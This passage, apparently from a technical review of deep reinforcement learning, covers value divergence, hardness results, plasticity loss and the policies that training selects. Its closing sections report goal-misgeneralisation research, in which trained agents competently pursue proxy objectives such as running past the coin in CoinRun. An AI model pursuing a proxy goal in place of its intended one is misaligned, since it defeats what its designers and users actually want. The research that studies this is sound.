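At a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, every update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value, although the correct value is zero. Each update changes w to move the first estimate towards its target, but this also moves the target 1.8 times as far in the same direction, so the gap between them grows.

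The growth in this example occurs only when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

Without function approximation, each state would have its own entry in a table. Updating the first state's estimate would leave the second state's estimate unchanged, and the first would settle at 0.9 times the second.

Bootstrapping means learning a value from other estimated values. If the learner waited for the actual return instead, its target would always be zero, and each update would multiply w by 0.9.

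Off-policy data come from a different distribution of states or actions than the policy being learned would produce. Here the learner never updates the second state. Suppose the second state leads back to itself, so an agent following the task spends most of its time there. Each update there multiplies w by 0.96. It takes two such updates for every update of the first state to stop w from growing, and on-policy data would contain many more.

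Murphy traces divergence to the fact that bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise any fixed objective. Gradient descent on a fixed error would eventually converge, but each bootstrapping update also changes the targets. The basic bootstrapping method does converge with on-policy data and a linear value function, but *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an example in which on-policy learning diverges. Divergence doesn't require a deep network either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses Baird's 1995 counterexample, a small task in which a linear value function diverges.

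DQN has all three ingredients. It bootstraps, as Q-learning does, and it trains its network by experience replay, sampling at random from a store of past steps. Many of those steps come from older versions of the policy.

### Target networks and other remedies

DQN's main protection is a target network, a copy of the network that supplies the targets and stays fixed for long periods. In the two-state example, suppose the learner refreshes the copy every 100 updates. Between refreshes the target stays at 1.8 times the copy's w, and the learner's w approaches that value. After 100 updates w has grown 1.8-fold, compared with 2,200-fold without the target network. But each refresh raises the target again, and after 1,400 updates w has grown by more than 2,200 times. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that a target network only slows the divergence in this example.

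Multi-step returns can stop the divergence. The learner adds up the actual rewards of the next n steps before it uses an estimate, which reduces the weight of that estimate from γ to γⁿ. If the second state leads back to itself, the target for the first state becomes 2γⁿw. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is smaller than w when n is at least 7, so w shrinks. In other tasks, longer returns are noisier and depend more on the actions the older policy took.

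More flexible function approximation can also help. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second parameter u to the example, so that the estimates became w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates at first grew as if they would diverge, but then converged to zero.

Taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states. Double Q-learning, the method that DDQN uses, chooses the action with one network and evaluates it with another, so the same error is less likely to affect both steps.

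### How often does it happen?

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to see how common divergence is in practice. They tested 336 settings on each game, with three runs per setting. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. They called estimates outside this range soft divergence.

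No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning showed soft divergence. Correcting the overestimation without using a target network for the values reduced the share to 33%, and double Q-learning with a target network reduced it to about 10%. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100, much like those in the two-parameter version of the example.

The table shows how other choices affected plain Q-learning.

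| Choice | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping after 1 step | 94% |
| Bootstrapping after 10 steps | 21% |
| Small network | 53% |
| Larger network | 67% |
| Uniform sampling of past experience | 52% |
| Strongest preference for steps with large errors | 77% |

The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, so the effect of network size surprised them. Larger networks still achieved the best scores. Runs with soft divergence generally played poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because their estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

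The experiment deliberately included bad settings, so 61% is a poor estimate of how often a well-tuned system diverges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also concludes that replay and target networks made DQN stable enough to work in practice without removing the underlying risk of divergence. Temporary errors probably harm near-optimality more often than lasting divergence does. While the estimates are badly wrong, the agent acts on them and collects worse data.

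### Good features may not be enough

Learning can take an impractical number of episodes even with a stable learning rule and a good representation. Suppose each state-action pair is described by d numbers, called its features, and the optimal Q-function is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has only d weights to find, and d suitable examples would determine them exactly if it could observe correct Q-values directly. This gives some reason to hope that the number of episodes depends on d and the length of the task but not on the number of states.

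*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved that a good representation does not guarantee sample-efficient learning if the Q-function is only approximately linear. In the paper's task, the agent chooses left or right at each level of a tree, and exactly one of the final states has a reward of 1. With twenty choices, there are about a million final states.

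Each state gets a feature vector that is nearly perpendicular to every other state's. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such vectors, and choosing them at random works. If the weights for each level of the tree are the feature vector of the state on the path to the reward, the weighted sum is about 1 for that state and about 0 for all the others, which matches the optimal values. But choosing these weights requires knowing where the reward is. Visiting a final state with no reward gives almost no information about the others, because their features have so little in common.

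If a task has H levels and the approximator has d features and error δ, the number of episodes needed to get within 0.5 of the optimum grows at least in proportion to the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2ᴴ and exp(dδ²/16). The result applies when δ is at least on the order of √(H/d), which is 0.1 for 100 levels and 10,000 features. It holds even if the learner knows where every action leads and doesn't know only the reward. The result also covers neural networks, because they can represent linear functions.

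A simple representation of the optimal policy doesn't help either. In the tree, a policy with one weight per level can represent the path to the reward, with a positive weight for left and a negative one for right. The policy has only 20 weights, but their signs can be combined in a million ways, just as in the task that rewards a single sequence of actions. Du and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard even when the best action stands out from the others by a clear margin in every state. However, a modest number of demonstrations from an optimal policy is enough.

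### Exactly linear values

Deterministic tasks are easy when the value function is exactly linear in the features. Wen and Van Roy found an algorithm that acts suboptimally in at most d episodes, however long it runs. The features in the tree are therefore so unhelpful because of the approximation error.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that when rewards are random, a learner may need exponentially many samples even if the optimal action-value function is exactly linear in the features. The number is exponential in the feature dimension d or the horizon H, whichever is smaller, even if the learner has a simulator that can start from any state.

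Their task is a tree with exponentially many actions in each state, and the same hidden action is best in every state. Taking it earns a reward and ends the useful part of the episode. Taking a new wrong action leads further down the tree. The only other rewards are random ones at the last level. The hidden action is only a tiny amount better than the rest at the bottom, but the difference grows by a constant factor with each level towards the top, where it is at least 1/4. If it doubled at each level of a 20-level tree, it could be as small as one in two million at the bottom. The learner must either guess the hidden action or take enough samples at the bottom to detect this difference among random rewards.

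*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed that a learner without a simulator can need exponentially many samples to get within 0.05 of the optimum, even when the best action is always better than the second-best by a fixed amount rather than a tiny difference. With a simulator, a learner could use that fixed gap to identify the best action efficiently.

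The construction again has exponentially many actions and one hidden best action. Each wrong action has at least a 50% chance of ending the useful part of the episode, so a learner that keeps choosing wrong actions has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 steps. The learner can get information about the best action only by taking it or by reaching the last level. A simulator removes the difficulty because the learner can start at the last level. Exploration algorithms gained a similar advantage in *Montezuma's Revenge* from resetting the game.

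The table shows which additional assumptions make learning efficient. "Polynomial" means that some algorithm can learn from a number of samples polynomial in quantities such as d and H, and "exponential" means that no algorithm can guarantee doing so.

| Assumption | Learning from episodes | Learning with a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q-function approximately linear, with δ of order √(H/d) or more | Exponential | Exponential |
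| Optimal policy exactly linear, with a clear margin | Exponential | Exponential |
| Optimal Q-function exactly linear | Exponential | Exponential |
| Same, with a fixed gap between the best and second-best actions | Exponential | Polynomial |
| Same, with a fixed gap and little randomness in the outcomes | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Optimal Q-function exactly linear in a fully deterministic task | Polynomial | Polynomial |
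| Transition probabilities and rewards exactly linear | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Wang and colleagues also proved that a fixed gap is enough if the features the agent encounters are hypercontractive, which roughly means that rare, extreme values don't dominate their averages. Most of the helpful assumptions therefore restrict the task, and using a better network cannot make them true.

The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee based on good features alone, but they don't show that failures are common in practice. Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases are not unusual, since almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. But engineers don't choose features at random, and a trained network often gives similar features to states with similar expected returns. A tree with one reward among a million final states is also unlike most of the BRIDGE tasks that PPO solved, where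 the best action could be identified from the returns of random play.

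## Why do networks fall short of the best behaviour they have already tried?

Berseth proposed a way to measure how far a trained agent falls short of the best episodes it played during training. With two standard algorithms, the agents' best episodes were typically two to three times as good as the performance of the policies they learned.

### Comparing an agent with its own best episodes

Berseth's estimator compares the learned policy's average return with the best episodes that the same agent has played. "Best" can mean the single best episode, the top 5% of all episodes or the top 5% of recent ones. To make tasks comparable, Berseth divides the difference by the distance between the best episodes and the initial policy:

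normalised gap = (best − learned)/(best − initial)

If the initial policy averages 100 points, the best episodes 1,100 and the learned policy 420, the gap is (1,100 − 420)/(1,100 − 100), or 0.68. A gap of 0 would mean that the learned policy matches the best episodes, and a gap of 1 would mean that it is no better than before training. In this estimator, "the best policy the data could support" therefore means one that reproduces the best episodes.

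Berseth trained PPO and DQN with four random seeds on tasks that included robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, full Atari games, simplified arcade games from MinAtar, and the survival game Craftax. There was almost no gap on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot that common algorithms handle well. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is notoriously hard to explore, the average return stayed near zero even though the agent played many high-scoring episodes.

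On Atari-5, five games used to represent the whole Atari benchmark, the normalised gap was about 0.68 for both algorithms, meaning the policies had made only about a third of the improvement that their best episodes showed was possible. The result was similar for recent episodes, so DQN failed to match behaviour still in its store of past experience. In many of the tasks, further training did not shrink the gap.

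An agent with a small gap can still have a poor policy, since an agent that never plays a good episode can easily match its best one. On Atari-5, DQN had higher average scores than PPO, but PPO came closer to its own best recent episodes. Adding the RND exploration bonus raised both algorithms' returns and widened their gaps. Berseth concludes that better exploration makes the learning problem worse, but since returns also rose, the wider gaps may only mean that the best episodes improved more than the average.

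### How much of the gap is luck?

In a random environment, the best episodes are partly due to luck. In the version of the left/right task where going right pays either 0 or 20 on a coin flip, the optimal policy always goes right and averages 10, ignoring discounting. Its top 5% of episodes all pay 20, twice the average. If the initial policy chose left and right equally often, and so averaged 5.5, the normalised gap is (20 − 10)/(20 − 5.5), or 0.69. An optimal policy would therefore appear to have a gap as large as the gaps on Atari-5.

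Berseth acknowledges that the estimator may overstate the gap, and tests DQN on deterministic versions of two MinAtar games, *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*. In a deterministic game, the agent could in principle earn the return of its best episode every time by repeating the same actions.

DQN takes occasional random actions, which can ruin a good episode. When Berseth switched these off in *Breakout*, the policy nearly matched the top 5% of its episodes, although the single best episode was better. Much of the apparent gap in *Breakout* therefore came from random exploration rather than a failure to learn. In *Space Invaders*, however, Berseth found a large gap between the best episode and the learned policy even without random actions.

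Luck therefore cannot explain the whole shortfall, at least in one small game. How much luck contributes to the 0.68 figure is unknown. The estimator can also err in the other direction, because a policy that combined good stretches from different episodes might beat every episode the agent has played.

### Stuck in a poor gait

Most research on the causes dates from 2018 to 2024 and used older network designs. Some of the weaknesses in those designs have since been fixed. One line of work studies how expected return varies with the policy's parameters, a function often called the landscape. Because the landscape is not concave, an algorithm that only moves uphill may stop at a policy that is better than its neighbours but far from optimal.

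Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, showed this on a grid of 25 cells with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise. Even so, about 25% of the random starting parameters led to a policy that went to the smaller reward. Small changes to that policy's parameters barely affected its expected reward, and none of the changes they sampled increased it. The convergence theorem for softmax policies does not rule this out, because every episode started in the same cell. Adding an entropy bonus that faded during training eliminated these failures.

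Robots can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose a one-legged robot has learned to move in short, stable hops. Leaning further forward might make it fall, and so might pushing off harder, even if doing both together would let it run. In that case, no small change improves the gait. Ahmed and colleagues took one poor policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and changed its parameters slightly in many random directions. The return curved downwards in about 85% of the directions and was nearly flat in the rest, as one would expect near a local maximum.

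Making the actions more random can smooth out such a landscape. Suppose the agent chooses a number. It earns a reward of 1 for a number between −1 and 1, 5 for a number between 3 and 5, and nothing for any other. The policy draws its number from a normal distribution, and training adjusts the mean, which starts at 0. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every draw earns 1 and the slope is zero. With a standard deviation of 2, some draws land between 3 and 5, and the expected reward rises steadily until the mean is about 3.9. If the designers then remove the randomness, the policy earns 5 every time.

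Ahmed and colleagues found this effect in Hopper and in Walker, a two-legged robot. Policies trained with more randomness had final returns two to eight times as high as those trained with a standard deviation of 0.1, even though the researchers removed the randomness for the comparison. In HalfCheetah, all the policies ended with similar returns. The shape of the landscape depends heavily on the task, even among robots with similar mechanics. These policies were linear functions with at most hundreds of parameters, and a large network has many more directions in which it could improve.

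### Steps in the wrong direction

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the algorithms follow the gradient when they train neural networks. It studies PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which typically estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. It compares such estimates with one based on ten million pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and negative for vectors more than 90 degrees apart.

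On a simulated humanoid, the similarity was low and fell further during training, in some cases to zero or below. The agents still improved, since many weakly correlated steps can add up to progress, but their returns were far below the maximum possible.

PPO also maximises a substitute for the expected return, called the surrogate objective, which it calculates from episodes played by the previous policy. Early in training, the two objectives tended to rise together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return, and for PPO this still happened when the researchers used far more data. The value network, which is meant to make the gradient less noisy, was off by about 50% on Walker. It still helped, since agents trained without any baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

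When Ilyas and colleagues estimated the humanoid's return around the current policy, the landscape looked fairly smooth with 100,000 state-action pairs but jagged with 2,000. Although this seems to suggest that noise is the main problem, it is compatible with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that agents get stuck even without noise, because a slope that is smooth near the current policy can still lead to a local maximum.

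### Learning too much from early data

In reinforcement learning, the data and the bootstrapped targets keep changing during training, whereas in most other machine learning the dataset is fixed. A network that has adapted to its early data may be worse at learning from later data.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that trains a Q-function and a policy together and includes an entropy bonus. In one experiment, they let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

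Nobody would train an agent this way, so another experiment used a more realistic setting, with nine updates per step from the start. The agent performed poorly. But a new agent with freshly initialised networks, given all the data the first had collected and the same nine updates per step, improved quickly and approached optimal performance.

This is better evidence of a learning shortfall than a comparison with the best episodes, because a few lucky episodes are unlikely to have had such an effect. The new agent later collected its own data too, but its only advantage over the failed agent was the old data, since both had started with fresh networks.

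The experiment suggests that periodically reinitialising some or all of the network's layers, while keeping the stored data, could help. On a set of simulated control tasks with a maximum return of 1,000 per episode, these resets raised SAC's typical return from 501 to 656. For DrQ, an algorithm that learns from images, they raised it from 569 to 762. Returns drop after each reset but usually recover within a few thousand steps. Deleting the stored data as well was very harmful.

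### Dormant neurons

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause inside the network. They divided each neuron's average activation by the average for its layer and called the neuron dormant if the result was at or below a small threshold. For example, if a layer's four neurons have average activations of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the last two are dormant at any threshold below 1. In DQN, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training.

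In a network trained to classify photographs with fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell. When the labels were shuffled during training, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. Dormant neurons also accumulated in reinforcement learning agents trained on a fixed set of recorded games, but their number fell when the moving targets were also replaced with fixed random ones. Moving targets, rather than changing data, therefore seem to be the main cause of dormant neurons in these agents.

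Deleting the dormant neurons did not affect an agent's performance, so they were contributing nothing. The harm appears when the network has to learn something new. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant neurons and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a well-performing agent. A freshly initialised network kept improving, while the previously trained network got worse. Both networks had the same targets, so the difference must have come from the previously trained network's history.

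A remedy called ReDo regularly looks for dormant neurons, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The neurons can then learn again, and the network's output hardly changes. DQN's scores collapsed when it made more updates per step, but with ReDo it benefited from the extra updates.

### Loss of plasticity

Researchers call a network's ability to learn new things its plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that DQN and its stronger variant Rainbow can lose this ability when the task keeps changing. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that this loss can also occur when the task stays the same.

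Researchers trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged "ant" walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. They then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. The average return rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. By the end, most of the network's neurons were dormant.

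Here, an experimenter who stopped after three million steps would have had a much better policy, even though a convergence theorem in the limit would suggest that longer training is always at least as good. The tasks in Laidlaw and colleagues' dataset had a limit of only five million steps, so their success rates give little evidence about whether a solution would last through a much longer run.

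Dohare and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising large weights, which they found grew steadily in standard PPO, but the penalty also made the weights too small for the policy to consistently choose good actions. They got better results by combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation, which constantly reinitialises a tiny share of the least-used neurons.

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that several methods developed to counter plasticity loss in supervised or off-policy learning failed with on-policy algorithms, and some did worse than no remedy. A group of methods they call "regenerative" worked consistently, including on *Montezuma's Revenge* and the Procgen games.

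### Different seeds, different policies

Training runs that differ only in their random seed often end with quite different returns. In Ahmed and colleagues' grid, the starting parameters alone determined which reward the policy ended up with, so the runs differed in more than speed. Gradually changing the parameters of one solution into those of the other made the return fall a long way before rising again. In Chung and colleagues' two-action task, the random draws alone led up to 22% of runs to settle on the worse action.

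The evidence that poor runs are stuck is weaker for large networks, because experiments stop after a fixed number of steps and a poor run may just be slow. A valley of lower returns between two solutions doesn't prove that a run is stuck either, since a curved path through the parameters might avoid it. But Nikishin and colleagues found that resets often reduced the differences between runs while raising returns, which suggests that some of the poor runs had been stuck. Noise probably causes some of the variation too. Ilyas and colleagues cite a claim that many problems with unstable training disappear when each update uses much more data.

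### What newer architectures have repaired

Until recently, making a network larger often did little to improve performance in reinforcement learning, or made it worse. *SimBa* (2024) introduced an architecture that rescales its inputs and the signals between its layers to a standard size. With this architecture, SAC kept improving on three humanoid tasks as the networks grew from 0.1 to 17 million parameters.

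Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed SimBa into SimbaV2, which also controls the size of the weights. If a weight vector has a length of 1, a sideways step of 0.1 turns it by about 6 degrees. If its length has grown to 10, the same step turns it by only 0.6 degrees, so the network adapts more slowly. SimbaV2 rescales most weight vectors to a length of 1 after every update. It also rescales the rewards and predicts a probability for each of a range of returns instead of a single expected return.

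Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation made plasticity loss worse. Their result may conflict with SimbaV2's because ordinary normalisation only rescales the signals between layers, while SimbaV2 also stops the weights from growing. Dohare and colleagues also found that limiting the weights helped.

Lee and colleagues compared the architectures on 57 simulated control tasks, with one million steps of experience on each. The last column shows SimbaV2 with four times as many updates per step.

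| Tasks | SAC | SimBa | SimbaV2 | SimbaV2, more updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 easier DeepMind Control tasks | 0.762 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| 7 hard DeepMind Control tasks | 0.136 | 0.706 | 0.729 | 0.769 |
| 10 MyoSuite tasks | 0.607 | 0.743 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| 14 HumanoidBench tasks | 0.279 | 0.606 | 0.776 | 0.822 |
| 5 MuJoCo tasks | 0.934 | 1.147 | 1.617 | 1.598 |
| All 57 tasks | 0.554 | 0.780 | 0.892 | 0.911 |

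The DeepMind Control scores are easier to compare with the optimum than the overall averages, because 1 is the most an episode can earn. The averages include MuJoCo scores, which are relative to an older algorithm and can exceed 1. On the seven hard DeepMind Control tasks, which involve simulated dogs and humanoids, plain SAC earned 14% of the maximum and SimbaV2 earned up to 77%. SimBa had already achieved most of this improvement. The remaining 23% is an upper limit on the average gap to the optimum, because even an optimal policy may miss some reward while the robot gets up to speed.

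SimbaV2 also seems to remove much of the need for resets. On the hard tasks, raising the number of updates per step above two did not improve SimBa's performance unless the researchers reset it. SimbaV2 kept improving up to eight updates per step, and resets made it slightly worse. A version of SimbaV2 with the changes to rewards and value prediction but without the new normalisation did not benefit from more updates, so the normalisation appears essential.

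Much deeper networks can now work too. Most reinforcement learning research has used networks with two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali and colleagues, 2025) used up to 1,024 layers to train agents to reach goals in simulated movement and manipulation tasks, and improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50. The agents received no rewards or demonstrations. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish the states an agent later reached from other states. The training targets come from recorded experience rather than the network's own value estimates, which may be one reason such deep networks could learn.

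In Berseth's experiments, by contrast, PPO's gap on HalfCheetah grew as the number of layers rose from 4 to 256, and DQN's gap on two Atari games grew when a larger network replaced the usual small one. These experiments used different algorithms and architectures, and they measured the gap rather than returns. Higher returns do not imply a smaller gap, because a better network's best behaviour can improve along with its average. Researchers could check whether the new architectures learn more from the same experience by repeating the test of Nikishin and colleagues, in which a fresh copy of the network is given a trained agent's data. If the fresh copy soon overtook the original, that would suggest the original was still failing to use the data it had collected.

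## Which policy does training select when several score well?

A network that keeps its ability to learn can still learn a worse policy than the best one it can represent, because the worse policy is simpler. In other tasks, such as the one with the red and green doors, several policies earn the highest possible return, and inductive bias determines which one the agent learns.

### A measure of simplicity

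Many settings of a network's parameters produce nearly the same policy, and some policies tolerate more variation in the parameters than others. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure complexity. The measure starts from a parameter setting where the optimality gap, which the paper calls "regret", has a local minimum, and includes all nearby settings whose gap is larger by at most ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A policy with a small λ is simple in the sense that many settings remain available even under a strict limit on the gap.

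Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, and the gap grows as a² + b² around its minimum. The settings that keep the gap within ε of its minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the gap grows as a² and b has no effect, these settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area to a hundredth but the strip's width only to a tenth. The unused parameter adds nothing to λ, which is why two policies of the same network can differ in complexity.

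Elliott and colleagues apply this measure to an idealised learner that keeps a probability for every setting of the parameters instead of following a gradient. Ordinary Bayesian inference would multiply each setting's prior probability by the likelihood of the data, but rewards are not likelihoods. Their learner uses the gap instead. After n episodes, the probability of a setting w is proportional to

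prior(w) × exp(−n × Gₙ(w))

where Gₙ(w) is an estimate of the gap of w from those episodes. Other policies may have produced the episodes, so the estimate gives each episode more or less weight depending on how likely the policy of w would have been to produce it. This distribution is the generalised posterior.

The probability of a whole region depends on both its gap and its volume. Settings whose gap is much more than 1/n above the local minimum receive little probability, and the volume of the rest is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to exp(−n × gap) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the free energy:

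free energy ≈ n × gap + λ × log n

The region of policies with the lowest free energy has the most probability. In the free energy, the gap in return between policies is multiplied by n, the number of episodes, while complexity is multiplied only by log n. With few episodes, a simple policy can therefore be more probable than one with a higher return, but as n grows the difference in return eventually outweighs the difference in complexity.

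### When the better policy takes over

Suppose one policy has a gap 0.05 smaller than another's but a λ 10 larger. Their free energies are equal when 0.05n = 10 log n, or n/log n = 200, which gives about 1,460 episodes. Until then, the simpler policy is more probable. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. After 1,400 episodes the simpler policy is about 11 times as probable as the better one, and after 1,500 the better policy is more than six times as probable.

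These numbers leave out smaller terms in the formula, including the effect of the prior, which can delay the switch or prevent it. They also depend on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the difference in gaps becomes 0.5 and the switch comes earlier, at about 90 episodes. Applying the formula to a real training run would therefore require knowing how strongly that run responds to reward.

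The proof of the formula requires that no possible episode earns more than the optimal return from its starting state. This holds in deterministic tasks if the network can represent an optimal policy. At a local minimum that isn't global, the proof also requires a condition on the variance of the estimated gap, which has to be checked case by case. This restricts the formula's use here because the simple policies of interest are usually suboptimal.

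### A mouse that learns in stages

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training behaves similarly, using a 13 × 13 grid with a wall around the edge. A mouse and a piece of cheese occupy two of the 121 cells inside the wall, which makes 14,520 possible states. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken. The researchers trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, without a baseline. The task is small enough that they could calculate the gap exactly throughout training.

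In the main runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of levels and in a random cell in the rest. The discount factor was 0.98. The policies went through three phases, in which their return plateaued for long periods, with fairly rapid transitions between them.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimated λ, 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
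| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The estimated complexity jumped at each transition, just as the gap fell. In the third phase it declined slowly while the policy barely changed, which suggests that further training produced simpler representations of the same behaviour. The researchers chose these settings because they produced both transitions in the largest share of runs. With other settings, some runs went straight from the first phase to the third.

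The theory predicts that the mouse will switch to the second phase later if the difference in return is smaller, and the effect of the discount factor fits this prediction. In the first phase, the mouse wastes moves by trying to go up when it is already in the top row, or left when it is already in the leftmost column. If it starts five rows down and five columns across from a cheese in the corner, it wastes about 2.5 moves on average, which reduces the return by about 5% at a discount factor of 0.98 and half as much at 0.99. According to a formula that the researchers fitted to their runs, if 40% of levels have randomly placed cheese, the mouse enters the second phase after about 600 updates at a discount factor of 0.97 and about 1,600 at 0.99.

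The researchers argue that more random cheese should strengthen the incentive to leave the first phase, but in the same fitted formula, each additional 10 percentage points of random cheese delays the second phase by about 70 updates.

No theorem connects the generalised posterior to gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues call this an open problem. The claim that plateaus in training correspond to switches in the posterior is a conjecture. Their experiment shows that complexity rises as the gap falls, but it does not test the predicted number of episodes. The slow recovery of softmax policies could also produce the plateaus. In the second phase the mouse hardly ever moves down or right, so a mouse with the cheese below it would learn slowly even if complexity had no effect.

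### The coin at the end of the level

If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, going to the corner is optimal, and seeking the cheese scores no better however long training continues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied such cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was at the far right in all 100,000 training levels. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

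They call this goal misgeneralisation. In the new levels, the agent keeps its abilities, such as jumping over obstacles, but earns little reward because it behaves as if it had a different objective. An agent that got stuck or fell into the first pit would also earn little, but that would be a failure of capability. The two failures need different remedies, and Langosco and colleagues argue that competent pursuit of the wrong objective can do more damage.

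In a *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A crude policy that chooses at random between moving right and jumping right collected it in 55.5%, because most of the coins were in the way. The agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a policy that cannot see the coin, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy did, so the coin may have had a slight influence.

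They found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in a simplified maze of 5 × 5 cells. Each object shares one feature with the training target, and the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must come from the network, the training method or the way the game draws its images.

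An agent can learn a substitute objective that matches the intended one imperfectly. In the Keys and Chests task, an agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the main difficulty. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that depend on simpler features or occur more often than the reward.

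Two parts of one agent can even learn different substitutes. The policy and the value function that PPO trained here shared most of their layers. In CoinRun, the value estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy had matched the value function, the agent would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it, but it continued to the right through the wall all 114 times that it got there. So the same episodes and the same reward had produced a policy of moving right and a value function that favoured the wall. (Whether an agent can also come to represent reward itself as its aim is a separate question.)

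### Perfect in training, wrong afterwards

The reward for reaching the coin was what the designers wanted, so these agents were not exploiting a faulty reward. It would have penalised an agent that ran past the coin, but on every training level, running to the end also got the coin. Running to the end and going to the coin therefore both maximised the training objective, which is the average return over the training levels. After the coin moves, the "run to the end" policy scores badly on the same reward.

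*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to training sets that contain a few distinguishing levels. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute objective, which the paper calls a proxy goal, falls more than C short of the optimum for the true goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.

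Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and a share β of the levels the agent meets after training. Suppose also that training guarantees only that the gap is at most ε. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, some policy meets this guarantee but, after training, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the optimum on the true goal. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and C is 0.8, a policy can be within 0.01 of optimal in training and more than 0.8 below the optimum afterwards.

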